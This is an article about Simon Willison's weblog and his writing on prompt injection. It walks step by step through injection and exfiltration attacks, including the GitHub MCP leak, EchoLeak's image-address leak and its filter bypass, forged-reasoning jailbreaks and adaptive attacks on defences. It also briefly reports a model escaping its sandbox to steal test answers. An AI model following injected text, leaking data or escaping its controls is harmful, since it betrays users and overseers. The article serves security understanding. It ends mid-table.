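# Simon Willison's Weblog on prompt injection, LLM security and AI agent risks

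## Simon Willison's weblog and how it covers language models

Simon Willison (born January 1981) is a British programmer and blogger. In 2003 and 2004 he worked with Adrian Holovaty and other developers to create Django, a Python framework for building websites. The Guardian hired him as a software architect in 2008. Two years later he and his wife, Natalie Downe, launched Lanyrd, a directory of conferences, which the ticketing company Eventbrite bought in 2013. He stayed on at Eventbrite as an engineering director before going independent. Willison writes in *About me* that he now works full time on open source tools for data journalism, most of them built around Datasette, his program for exploring and publishing data.

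Simon Willison has kept his weblog since 2002, and for twenty years he wrote there mainly about programming and the web. In November 2026 he traced a fault in Datasette to a quirk of the Firefox browser, opened the 24-year-old bug report, and found that an early comment linked to a complaint he had written in 2002 and forgotten.

Willison turned to language models in 2022. That summer he published a beginner's guide to GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI, and in September he named an attack on software built with such models "prompt injection". ChatGPT appeared in November. By 11 November 2026 his homepage listed 2,021 posts tagged "llms" and 2,318 tagged "ai".

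A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text to continue whatever text it receives, which lets it answer questions, write and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all run on one. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents. A tool is a function that software lets the model call, such as reading email, fetching a web page or running code. The model only writes the request. The surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there.

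The fourth term, "agent", bothered Willison for years. He asked his Twitter followers to define it, got 211 answers, and had Gemini sort them into 13 groups. In September 2025 he settled on a definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), writing that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop is the cycle of request and result just described, and the goal determines when it stops. He considered adding that a user must set the goal, but left that out because one model can already set goals for another. He chose a definition because a technical term wastes everyone's time if two people in a conversation mean different things by it, and by then most engineers who built agents meant this. Others still used the term differently, and a month later Willison was complaining about an OpenAI press pack that called an agent a system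 able to "do work independently on behalf of the user".

In the same essay he dismissed the idea of agents replacing human staff as science fiction, because a program can't take responsibility for a mistake the way a person can. As a claim about capability, this soon became outdated. Nine months later he was describing a model that did several days' worth of work in a few hours. His point about responsibility doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

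### What he publishes, and who pays for it

Long articles are a small part of the output. In the monthly archives, Willison lists 118 posts for May 2026 and 123 for July:

| Type of post | What it holds | May 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | Long articles | 9 | 7 |
| Links | A pointer to another page, with his comments | 20 | 37 |
| Quotations | A passage by someone else and a line on its source | 19 | 17 |
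| Notes | Short remarks of his own | 5 | 8 |
| Beats | Activity elsewhere: software releases, forum comments, wildlife sightings | 59 | 49 |
| Newsletters | Editions of his email newsletter | 6 | 5 |

Every tag has its own page and feed, so a reader can follow a single topic, such as Datasette, and skip the rest. Willison also sends out a free newsletter about once a week. People who sponsor him for $10 a month or more get a shorter monthly one, which he advertises with the line "pay me to send you less". The site runs on Django, and he publishes its contents as a Datasette database that anyone can query.

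In June 2025 Willison added a disclosures section to his biography page, calling his credibility one of his most valuable assets. He takes no money for writing about particular subjects. He reports no payments from LLM vendors except OpenAI, which paid for his time at a GPT-5 preview that it filmed for a video. He accepts early access to products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, often under a non-disclosure agreement or embargo, and often with free usage credits. He also discloses smaller items, such as a free ticket from Microsoft to a GitHub conference.

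Willison refused sponsorship for years, but in February 2026 he began selling a line of text at the top of the site by the week, a model he borrowed from the security blogger Troy Hunt. Sponsors get no say over what he writes, but many of them sell AI products or the infrastructure behind those products. In June 2026 the banner above *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* (2026), his review of an Anthropic model, advertised Amazon's cloud business, whose chips Anthropic uses to train and run Claude.

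His disclosure policy deals well with the worry that companies are buying posts, but not with the wider worry that he is too close to the vendors. A company that gives out early access can stop, and an embargo lets it choose when the first informed reviews appear. He also does consulting, and names a client only where he himself sees a conflict. His software and his readership both grow with enthusiasm for LLMs, whoever makes them, and no disclosure could remove that interest. His habit of publishing the command he ran, the full transcript and the cost helps more than the policy, because a reader who distrusts his verdict can run the test again.

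Willison usually tries a model before judging it, but he sometimes posts about one before trying it. On 24 July 2026, he linked to the launch of Claude Opus 5, passed on the company's description and the good early reports, and told readers he hadn't used it yet.

### One release, followed through a day

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Willison had no early access this time and published his review that evening, after about five and a half hours of use. He begins by reporting that Fable cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models, and could take in a million tokens at once. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word.

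Next he tested Fable's knowledge by asking it, with web search off, to list his open source projects. Fable produced a long list with dates, while Claude Opus 4.8 named only a handful. He took this, along with Fable's speed and price, as a sign that it was very large, perhaps the largest model any company had released, though he noted that Anthropic had disclosed nothing about its size. His test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 weakens that inference, because it listed more projects than Fable did in response to the same prompt.

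Willison spent the rest of the day on real work. The week before, he had released a sandbox, an environment with fixed rules about which files and networks a program can reach, for a cut-down version of Python. He asked Fable to make it run the full language. Fable couldn't download two files it needed, so he fetched them, and after some further prompting it produced a working package. He then had it add a feature to Datasette Agent, his assistant for querying databases, so that a tool could pause partway through for the user's approval. Fable's first working version used awkward workarounds. When he let it change the underlying library too, it replaced them with proper features, and he released the result the same day. The day's tokens would have cost $110.42 at list price, $99.26 of it in a single session, but he was paying $100 a month for a subscription.

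This is good evidence that Fable could do serious programming, because the code exists and people can use it. It is weaker evidence about whether Fable was better than its rivals, since Willison gave none of them the same jobs. The price also changed after the first day. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, Willison recorded a cut to $8 and $40, still 80 times the price of the cheapest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. He regularly warns that price comparisons can mislead, because models use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. For example, his October 2026 posts show that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same list price, but the testing firm Artificial Analysis spent $5,324 running its benchmark on Astra and $13,129 running it on Fable.

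### The pelican

The Fable review ends with five drawings of a pelican on a bicycle. Since October 2024, Willison has given nearly every new model the same prompt, "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG describes a picture in text, as shapes and coordinates, so a model that only writes text can draw one. The model must place the wheels, frame and beak without seeing them.

Willison began the pelican benchmark as a joke about how hard models are to compare. For about a year, better models did draw better pelicans. In *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (2026), he judged that link "mostly severed" because GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was drawing better pelicans than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, though he didn't believe it was as capable as Fable. The test also doesn't measure how reliably models keep using tools as a conversation grows, which he thinks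 matters most in current models. He told readers not to compare models by their pelicans.

He still runs it, partly because it forces him to get each model working. It also led him to infer that Moonshot, a Chinese company, was adding a hidden instruction of about 85 tokens to every request to its Kimi K3 model. The prompt, about ten words long, counted as 95 tokens on Kimi K3 but 10 in OpenAI's software, and the word "hi" alone counted as 86 on Kimi K3. By September, in *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican* (2026), he found it most useful to compare one model's drawings at different effort settings. At the two lowest settings, Fable 5.1 drew its pelican for about ten cents. At the highest, it took nearly 14 minutes, cost $3.30, and drew the best pelican he had seen from an Anthropic model.

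The most common objection is that AI companies must be training for the test by now. Willison replied in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025) that they would get caught, because he would ask for other animals on other vehicles and see that those drawings were worse. The programmer Dylan Castillo did this systematically. For *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (2026), he had seven models draw eight animals on six vehicles, three times each, and used another model to score the 1,008 pictures. Pelicans on bicycles ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. Because some pairings are harder to draw, Castillo also checked whether any company's pelicans on bicycles scored higher than its other pelicans and other bicycles would predict. None did by a statistically significant margin.

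This is only partly reassuring, because the margins of error were wide, around 0.6 of a point on a five-point scale, and the test could have missed a modest boost. It would also miss a company that had trained on animals riding vehicles in general, and Willison reports that Google's staff have worked specifically on SVG drawing. The model that came nearest to a suspicious result was GLM-5.2, the same one that had been outdrawing Fable. One of Willison's readers took a small Qwen model whose pelican Willison had preferred to Claude Opus 4.7's, asked it for a sloth on a skateboard, and got something barely recognisable. One sloth is weak evidence, but so is the single pelican Willison has often shown for each model. Willison praised Castillo's method as far more diligent than his own spot checks and called his own benchmark "deeply unscientific".

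### Reading the instructions

A better-grounded part of Willison's method is reading vendors' system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before whatever the user types. Anthropic publishes current and past system prompts for its consumer apps, but not for its programming tool, Claude Code. Willison keeps copies and compares each version with the previous one, line by line.

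In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Willison compared the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The new one had a long passage forbidding Claude to reproduce lyrics, even when a user pastes in the lines one at a time and describes the song as their own. Another passage barred drawings of known characters. In Anthropic's example, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl. Willison typed in the parent's request and got the axolotl. He also noticed that the new prompt no longer had an instruction about ending abusive conversations. When he asked Fable 5.1 about the tool for ending them, it could still describe when it would use it, so the published prompt does not fully describe how the product behaves.

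He doubted that the timing of the lyrics passage was a coincidence, because two music publishers had sued Anthropic over song lyrics days before. Anyone can check that the wording changed, but the motive is his guess, if a likely one.

He took the same approach to a more serious matter with Grok 4, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 several users noticed that Grok, when asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, sometimes looked up Musk's opinion first. Willison heard of this from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, paid $22.50 for an account and asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. On his first attempt, Grok displayed its search for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views but often* (2025) names him among the users who reproduced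 the behaviour.

In *Grok* (2025), Willison also tried to explain why Grok searched for Musk's views. He got the model to print its system prompt and found no instruction to consult Musk, only one to look for sources representing all sides. He also tried another user's variation, asking who "one" should support instead of who "you" support, and Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides without searching for Musk. His best guess was that Grok, when asked for its own view, reasoned from the fact that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. He thought the behaviour was probably unintended. Four days later xAI gave nearly the same account and added a line to the prompt telling Grok to answer from its own analysis. Companies rarely confirm an outsider's diagnosis of their model so quickly, but xAI also had the most reason to prefer an innocent explanation.

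### Software, yearly reviews and vocabulary

Willison makes most of the pelicans with LLM, a program he first released in 2023 and named after the technology. Users type a command to send a prompt to almost any model, and the program records the replies. Small add-ons connect it to each vendor's models or to models on the user's own computer. Writing an add-on requires learning how a new model counts tokens, outputs its reasoning and fails, and much of the detail in his release posts comes from this work. An outside researcher reported two flaws in Willison's own code that could send a user's secret OpenAI key to a different company, and he fixed them in November 2026.

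Every December Willison reviews the year. *2025* (2025) was the third of these reviews, and in September 2026 he turned a conference keynote into an interim one. The reviews have spread his way of dividing up the period. In January 2026 he called the models of late 2025 an "inflection point", where a small improvement suddenly made much harder programming problems solvable. By May, *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the software writer Martin Fowler's site, had quoted the remark and taken its title from the idea.

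Willison's early explanations reached people well outside programming. In February 2023 he collected the strangest conversations that users had posted with Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney, which had argued with one person about what year it was and threatened another. That April he wrote two posts about what to tell newcomers. One proposed thinking of a language model as a "calculator for words", good at summarising or rewriting text you give it but poor as a source of facts. The other argued that people needed a plain warning that ChatGPT will lie to them, because they were believing its false answers. Some had objected that a program cannot "lie" because lying requires intent, but Willison thought that debate could wait.

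Willison has helped establish the meaning of several terms he didn't invent. In May 2024 he took up "slop", a word already circulating online for unwanted AI-generated content. He credited a post by a Twitter user called deepfates and argued that the word could do for AI text what "spam" had done for email. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" in February 2025 for programming by prompt without looking at the code. Willison has defended that narrow meaning ever since, because people began to apply the term to any programming with AI help. "Context engineering", which means choosing what goes into a model's prompt, caught on in June 2025 after posts by Tobi Lütke, head of the online shopping company Shopify, and then Karpathy. Willison backed it over the older "prompt engineering", which many people took to mean typing things into a chatbot.

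### Where he stands

Willison uses LLMs every day and writes about them with evident pleasure. He has also filed about 350 posts under a tag for AI ethics, and when he writes about harms, he often objects to the way critics argue. In 2023 he posted a passage by the programmer Danilo Campos warning that people who call AI useless lose everyone who has found it useful. In 2025 he posted one by the writer Anil Dash, who accepted the substance of nearly every common criticism of AI but observed that scathing posts had done nothing to slow its adoption. Posting these passages doesn't mean he endorses them, but both question the way critics argue.

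He can be equally impatient with enthusiasts. In July 2026 he recommended an essay by the consultant Nik Suresh about companies losing their judgement over AI. One executive in the essay wrote an AI-centred strategy for an organisation with more than $2 billion in revenue, then admitted to never having used an AI tool. Willison has also acknowledged his own misplaced optimism. When a lawyer first made headlines for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, Willison expected the publicity to deter others. Two years later he linked to a database of such cases and called his assumption naive.

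Willison writes about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently strip it of control, mainly when an event raises it, as one did in July 2026. During a security test with its safeguards off, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. Willison called it "science fiction that happened". The same day he posted a less alarmed view from the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thought that an open model from 2025 could have done as much and that the surprising part was how weak OpenAI's sandbox was. In his 2025 essay on agents, Willison had written that AI agents, unlike people, cannot form goals of their own. Someone worried about losing control of AI could answer that this model broke out without needing any goal beyond passing its test.

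Willison's critics mostly think he is too kind to the technology, and some of his readers have called him a shill. A July 2026 note lends their view some support. In it he calculated that Google's total water use in 2025 roughly equalled that of 40 golf courses in California's Coachella Valley, and suggested that the big data centre companies buy some courses and turn them into parks. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't address the effect on a town whose own water supply a data centre uses. His defenders point to posts like one from May 2026, in which he questioned the value of building software in an hour with AI if he would then abandon it. Willison himself answers the charge with his security writing, in which he has told vendors for years that a defence against prompt injection that works 99% of the time gets a failing grade.

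## Prompt injection: the name, the mechanism and the case against filters

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed on Twitter that text pasted into a GPT-3 prompt could override the prompt's own instructions. He asked the model to translate a passage from English into French. The passage was a command to ignore those instructions and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. Goodside then added a warning that the passage might contain tricks and told the model to keep translating, but it still output the taunt.

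Willison wrote up the examples the next day, 12 September, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He argued that this was a security flaw because developers were already building software the same way. He proposed calling it prompt injection, after SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any mention of remote work. Strangers soon got it to threaten the president and repeat its own instructions.

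### Who came first

Others found the flaw and used the name before Willison did. Preamble, an AI security company, reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and kept the report private until 22 September. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2026) reproduces the company's first email and records that OpenAI confirmed receipt within half an hour. On 13 May a Twitter user called himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3 were vulnerable to an equivalent of SQL injection, and called it a prompt-injection attack. Willison (2025) reposted that tweet and credited its writer with coining the term four months before he did.

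The Economist wrote in September 2025 that Willison "and others independently coined" the term (quoted in Willison, 2025). That seems fair, since the comparison with SQL would occur to many web programmers and there is no sign that Willison had seen the tweet. In *5 Years of Defending AI*, Preamble claims the discovery but credits Willison with the name.

### How an injection works

In a translation service built on GPT-3, the developer writes a fixed instruction to translate whatever follows into French, and a user supplies the text. The program joins the two into one string, which the model receives as a single sequence of tokens. Nothing in that sequence reliably marks where the developer's words stop and the user's begin. The model continues the sequence, so if the user wrote about a dog and some chickens, as Willison did in his own test, the most likely continuation is a translation.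 But if the user's text contains a command, the prompt has two competing instructions, and the model may follow the user's instead of the developer's.

Small changes in wording can decide whether an injected command works. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, tried six versions of Goodside's command on GPT-3 for the security firm NCC Group. Four worked, and GPT-3 translated the other two into French. All four successful versions shared a word with the developer's instruction, and Selvi thought this was why they worked. Six examples are too few to establish that, but they show how hard it would be to write a rule for what counts as an attack.

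Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on programs that use the SQL language to send commands to databases, but it can't be fixed the same way. In SQL injection, a careless program builds its database command by pasting in whatever username a visitor types. An attacker can type a quotation mark followed by a command to delete a table, and the database will run it. Programmers reliably prevent this with parameterised queries. They send the command with a placeholder and supply the username separately, so the database treats the username as data whatever characters it contains.

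Willison at first hoped for the same thing in language models, with one parameter for instructions and others for data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for each, and that commands placed in the data field still worked. In April 2023 Willison added a note to his post calling the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with current models. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he had already quoted the programmer known as Glyph, who explained that SQL injection is a mistake in syntax and can be removed by correcting it, whereas a prompt in English has no formal syntax to correct.

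### Indirect injection and jailbreaking

In Goodside's direct attack, the attacker typed the text into the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described an indirect form. When an application fetches web pages or reads email, an attacker who never touches the application can leave instructions in a page or message, which the application then adds to a prompt. The victim is the application's user. In October 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tried this on a version of Claude that could operate a computer. His web page asked it to download and run a file, which Willison called about the simplest attack that could possibly work.

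An indirect attack can also spread from one document to another. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described work by Håkon Måløy on Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Måløy hid instructions in a document that a user might give Copilot as source material. Copilot could follow the instructions while drafting a new document and copy them into it, and the new document could then pass them on if it was used as source material. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before publication but still had no fix for the whole class of attack.

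Many people use "prompt injection" for any trick that makes a chatbot misbehave, including jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse, such as bomb-making instructions. Willison objected to this usage in March 2024. His definition, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, requires an application that joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text. For example, a hidden line in an email could make an assistant forward the owner's other messages.

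He cares about the difference because the two problems need different defences. In an interview with the analyst firm RedMonk, he warned against confusing moderation, which stops a model from saying bad things, with security, which stops an attacker from making it leak data or misuse its tools. A company that thinks its only risk is embarrassment may buy a filter for rude output and leave its email assistant open to attack.

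He has persuaded some specialists. Sander Schulhoff, who runs competitions in attacking language models, changed his own definitions after an online discussion that included Willison, as he recounts in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*. Two standards bodies, OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software flaws, and MITRE, which catalogues attack techniques, have adopted Willison's term but not his distinction. Both classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks*.

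Other researchers define jailbreaking as a user working against the model's designer, and prompt injection as an outsider working against the user. This distinction suits email assistants but fits Goodside's translation example poorly, because the attacker there is the user. Willison's definition covers both cases because it depends only on how the application builds its prompt.

### The case against filters

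Within a week of naming the flaw, Willison wrote a post, later collected in his series *Prompt injection* (2025), arguing against using a second model to detect attacks. Developers were proposing to screen the incoming text, to screen the model's answer, or to put their own instruction after the untrusted text instead of before it. He thought each proposal sounded promising but invited a counter-attack. His favourite counter-attack was by Marco Buono, whose injection also got the detector to report that nothing had happened.

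Filters also block legitimate text. For security, web forums once deleted anything that looked like HTML, the code of web pages, which made the forums useless for discussing HTML. A translation service that rejects text resembling an injection could not translate Willison's posts on the subject.

His main objection was that a programmer who patches a prompt can't prove that no other wording will get through, whereas the fix for an SQL injection is known to work. The programmer also has to start again whenever the vendor releases a new model. Attackers look for whatever gap remains, which is why he considers 99% a failing grade.

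Simple arithmetic supports Willison's case against filters. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If a better defence lets through only one attempt in 1,000, an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same odds, and a program can send those overnight. Perez and Ribeiro (2022) observed in *Ignore Previous Prompt* that GPT-3's randomness helps attackers this way, because an attack that fails once may work on a later try.

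Real attempts are not independent, though, so an attacker's chance of eventually succeeding may be lower or higher than if they were. A message that has failed 50 times may never work, and a defender who notices the first 20 attempts can block the sender. But an attacker who learns from each failure improves as he goes.

In the same 2022 post, Willison allowed that 95% protection might be good enough for some applications, and that a strange answer hardly matters if only the person who asked for it sees it. But he also wrote that some systems should not be built at all until someone finds a robust solution.

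The Economist made a more interesting objection in September 2025, arguing that people who build on language models should think like Victorian engineers, who used wide tolerances and redundancy because they could not be sure of their materials. Willison mostly agreed with the comparison but disliked the article, because an adversary looks for the weak point. Unlike the load on a bridge, an attacker will keep trying until he finds it, and then tell others where it is.

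Willison is right about this when a single successful attack can do the damage, as when someone steals a password. The engineers have the stronger argument when losses are small, reversible and quickly noticed. Banks, for instance, tolerate some card fraud. The disagreement is partly about which kind of system people are building, and people were increasingly giving agents access to whole inboxes.

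### Twelve defences against persistent attackers

For three years Willison's case rested on reasoning and anecdotes. In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested it at scale in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They took 12 published defences against injection or jailbreaking. For most of these, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. The team suspected that the earlier tests were too easy, because most had used either a fixed list of known attacks or weak automated ones. Their own attacks adapted to each defence, typically by having a program propose attack texts, score the results and use the scores to write better ones.

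| Type of defence | How it works | Defences tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra instructions or markers that stress the real task | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training | Teaching the model with examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | A separate model that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
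| Secret knowledge | A hidden test that an injection should disturb | Data Sentinel, MELON | Above 80% for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and a $20,000 prize fund. On selected scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time.

Filters struggle because many of the successful attacks looked like routine office procedure. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block many genuine messages. Some attacks presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, doesn't help when the attack claims to serve that request.

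The automated attackers had large computing budgets and, in the filter tests, could see the detector's confidence score after every attempt, advantages that a stranger sending email would lack. The human participants had much less information but still beat every scenario. Nasr and colleagues saw some value in filters as a lightweight way to stop unsophisticated attacks, which is close to Willison's allowance that filters may catch 95% of attacks. They also stressed that failing to break a defence in such a test does not prove it sound.

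Willison was pleased with the study but did not share the researchers' hope that better testing would lead to reliable defences. The 12 defences had failed so completely that he didn't expect any reliable ones soon. He recommended designing systems on the assumption that injections will succeed, and pointed readers to a Meta rule that limits what an agent may do at one time.

### Why models mistake the source of text

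Since GPT-3, vendors have added something like the separate parameters Willison asked for. Software now wraps each part of a prompt in tags that mark its role: the developer's system prompt, the user's message, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. Vendors train models to give these roles different amounts of authority, so that a model should treat a command inside a web page only as information. In 2024 Willison added a note to one of his first posts on prompt injection, saying that system prompts had not proved fully reliable. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation for why they fail.

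Part of their evidence comes from the internal activity of four openly available models. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each kind of tag and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then tested it on real user messages that they had labelled as tool output. The classifier still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user. The user-like style of the writing had more effect on how the models represented the text than the tag did.

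They also exploited this weakness by writing fake reasoning in the style of the target model and attaching it to a harmful request. Six OpenAI models had complied with at most 4% of such requests, whether plain or in standard jailbreaks. With the fake reasoning, compliance rose to between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models and above 80% for the other three. Absurd justifications, such as one that depended on the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%). But when another model rewrote the fake reasoning to keep the argument and remove the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

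That last result deserves its fame, but it covers only forged reasoning in a chat, which Willison would call jailbreaking. Style also may not account for the whole drop, because a rewrite changes many features of a text at once. Ye and colleagues tested ordinary injections in a separate experiment, hiding the same command in web pages with 212 different framings and running 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file. The success rate rose from 2% when the model's internal activity least resembled its response to a user to 70% when it most resembled that response.

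Willison wrote in June 2026 that the paper confirmed that models can't distinguish privileged text from untrusted text. This overstates the result, because the experiments show only that particular models do this badly, and the researchers leave open whether different training or design could fix it. In August he found related evidence from larger commercial models. Another team had got a model to plan data theft in its private reasoning, then fed that reasoning to a second model, which was much more likely to follow instructions that arrived this way.

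### Six thousand failed emails

One result in the role confusion paper favours the vendors. Ye and colleagues first tried a standard injection, a web page containing a fake user command to upload the secret file. It worked 26% of the time on the smallest open model and at most 2% of the time on the other five. They attribute the low success rates to memorisation, meaning the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but not to tell where text comes from. Adding forged reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. Still, Perez and Ribeiro had found in 2022 that more capable models were easier to attack, and by 2026 training seemed to have reversed that for common attacks.

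The best-known public test began in February 2026. Fernando Irarrázaval, a programmer, set up an assistant called Fiu on OpenClaw, an open source program for running personal agents, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. He gave it a file of secrets and about 15 lines of instructions never to reveal them or to act on commands in email. He then invited the public to email it. The prize for extracting the file eventually reached $1,000, according to the challenge's website, hackmyclaw (2026). In three days, 1,600 people sent 4,000 emails, as Irarrázaval reported in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026). By June, about 2,000 people had made about 6,000 attempts, and none had succeeded.

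This result is meaningful, because 6,000 straight failures would have been almost impossible if each email had even a 1% chance of working. If the emails were independent attempts of equal quality, the success rate was below about one in 2,000, with 95% confidence. But by the same calculation Willison uses, with a larger number, an attacker with a one in 2,000 chance per message would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 2,000 messages.

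The emails were also unrepresentative of serious attacks. Fiu didn't reply to failed attempts, so most people sent a message or two and learned nothing from the result, whereas the attackers in the 2025 study could adjust to feedback. Around the 500th email, Fiu noted in its memory that it was probably in a security exercise. It also began skipping messages it considered likely attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. An assistant with an ordinary inbox would have less reason for suspicion, and its owner would not want it to skip messages. Irarrázaval thought a patient attacker exchanging 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than one sending 20 variations at once.

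A month after the June count, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, called it the company's "least prompt injectable model yet" and pointed to its system card, the report on testing that accompanies a release. He wrote that the model was very hard to inject successfully, both in Anthropic's evaluations and against human attackers. Cherny works for Anthropic and was comparing Opus 5 with its earlier models. His account supports the view that training is helping, but it doesn't establish how often an attacker who studies Opus 5 for a month would succeed.

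Willison has changed his mind about part of this. In 2022 he doubted that any amount of patching would keep determined people out, and the early evidence supported him. After the email challenge, Willison (2026) wrote that the labs' training did "appear effective in making these attacks much harder to pull off", which matched what he had seen himself. In August, Anthropic reported that 720 attempts had all failed against its newest models running with an extra safeguard. Willison wrote that he would love to believe it and asked for more independent confirmation.

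Willison wrote that 6,000 failed attempts provide "no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach, and he still advised against deploying any system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage.

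## The lethal trifecta: how an AI agent can leak private data

Willison has documented the theft of private data more than any other harm from prompt injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, posted on 16 June, Willison (2025) named three conditions that make this theft possible when a single agent meets them all. The agent has access to private data, takes in untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could control), and can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out, known in security as exfiltration.

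The theft needs all three conditions, so removing any one of them blocks it. An agent without access to private data has nothing to leak. If it never reads untrusted content, an attacker can't give it instructions. If it can't send anything out, the data won't leak even when the model follows an injected instruction. A developer who removes one condition therefore doesn't have to rely on the model or a filter to recognise the attack.

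Willison arrived at the formula gradually. In November 2023 he called such attacks inevitable in any system that combines private data with untrusted input, which are two of the three conditions. By April 2025 he had added the third, a way to send the data out. He was using the phrase "lethal trifecta" by 26 May, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, three weeks before the article that defined it. *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025) explains the name. People had guessed the meaning of "prompt injection" and got it wrong, so he chose a term they couldn't guess, hoping they would have to look up what the three things were.

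### One theft, step by step

The May post was about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting LLM applications to outside tools and data. An MCP server is usually a small program that a user installs to give a model a set of tools. GitHub stores programmers' code in public and private repositories, and its official MCP server lets a model read them. The model can also read issues, which are bug reports that anyone can file on a public repository, and create pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code.

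In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the security firm Invariant Labs set up a demonstration account with a public Pac-Man game and several private repositories. They then filed an issue on the game, as any stranger could, saying that the game's author deserved more recognition and asking for a description of him and a list of everything else he was working on. The account's owner asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. Claude read the request, looked through the private repositories, and put what it found into a pull request on the public one. Anyone could then read the names of the private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America, and his salary.

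The private repositories held the private data, the issue contained the untrusted content, and the agent leaked the data through the pull request. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

GitHub could not fix this with a patch, because every tool had worked as designed. Invariant Labs, which was promoting a product that enforces such rules, proposed that an agent be allowed to access only one repository per session. In the demonstration, this rule would have cut off the private data as soon as Claude opened the public repository. It would also stop an agent from doing legitimate work across two repositories.

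### How a picture can carry data out

Images and links can also leak data, though less obviously than a pull request. To show an image, a browser sends a request to the server named in the image's address, and that address can include other text. If an injection gets a chatbot to display an image from the attacker's server with the user's password at the end of its address, the server receives and records the password. A link works the same way, except that the user has to click on it.

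EchoLeak, a flaw that the firm Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed private data to leak through an image. Copilot answers questions by searching a company's email and documents. According to Willison in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the attack began with an ordinary email to an employee. Microsoft had a filter for injections, but the researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if to a human reader and never mentioning AI. They padded the email with sections on topics such as staff leave, so that Copilot would retrieve it when the employee asked about one of them. The instructions told Copilot to find the most sensitive information it could and put it in an image address.

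Microsoft had two more defences. Copilot removed outside links and images written in the common form of Markdown, the notation chatbots use for formatting, but Microsoft had overlooked a second form. The browser would also load images only from approved sites, but these included every Microsoft Teams address, and one Teams address would forward a request to any server. The employee never had to click on anything. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June.

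### The record since 2023

Willison has collected cases like this since April 2023. The table sorts most of the cases in his *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* and his trifecta posts by how data could get out, and gives the date he wrote about each.

| Way out | Products |
|---|---|
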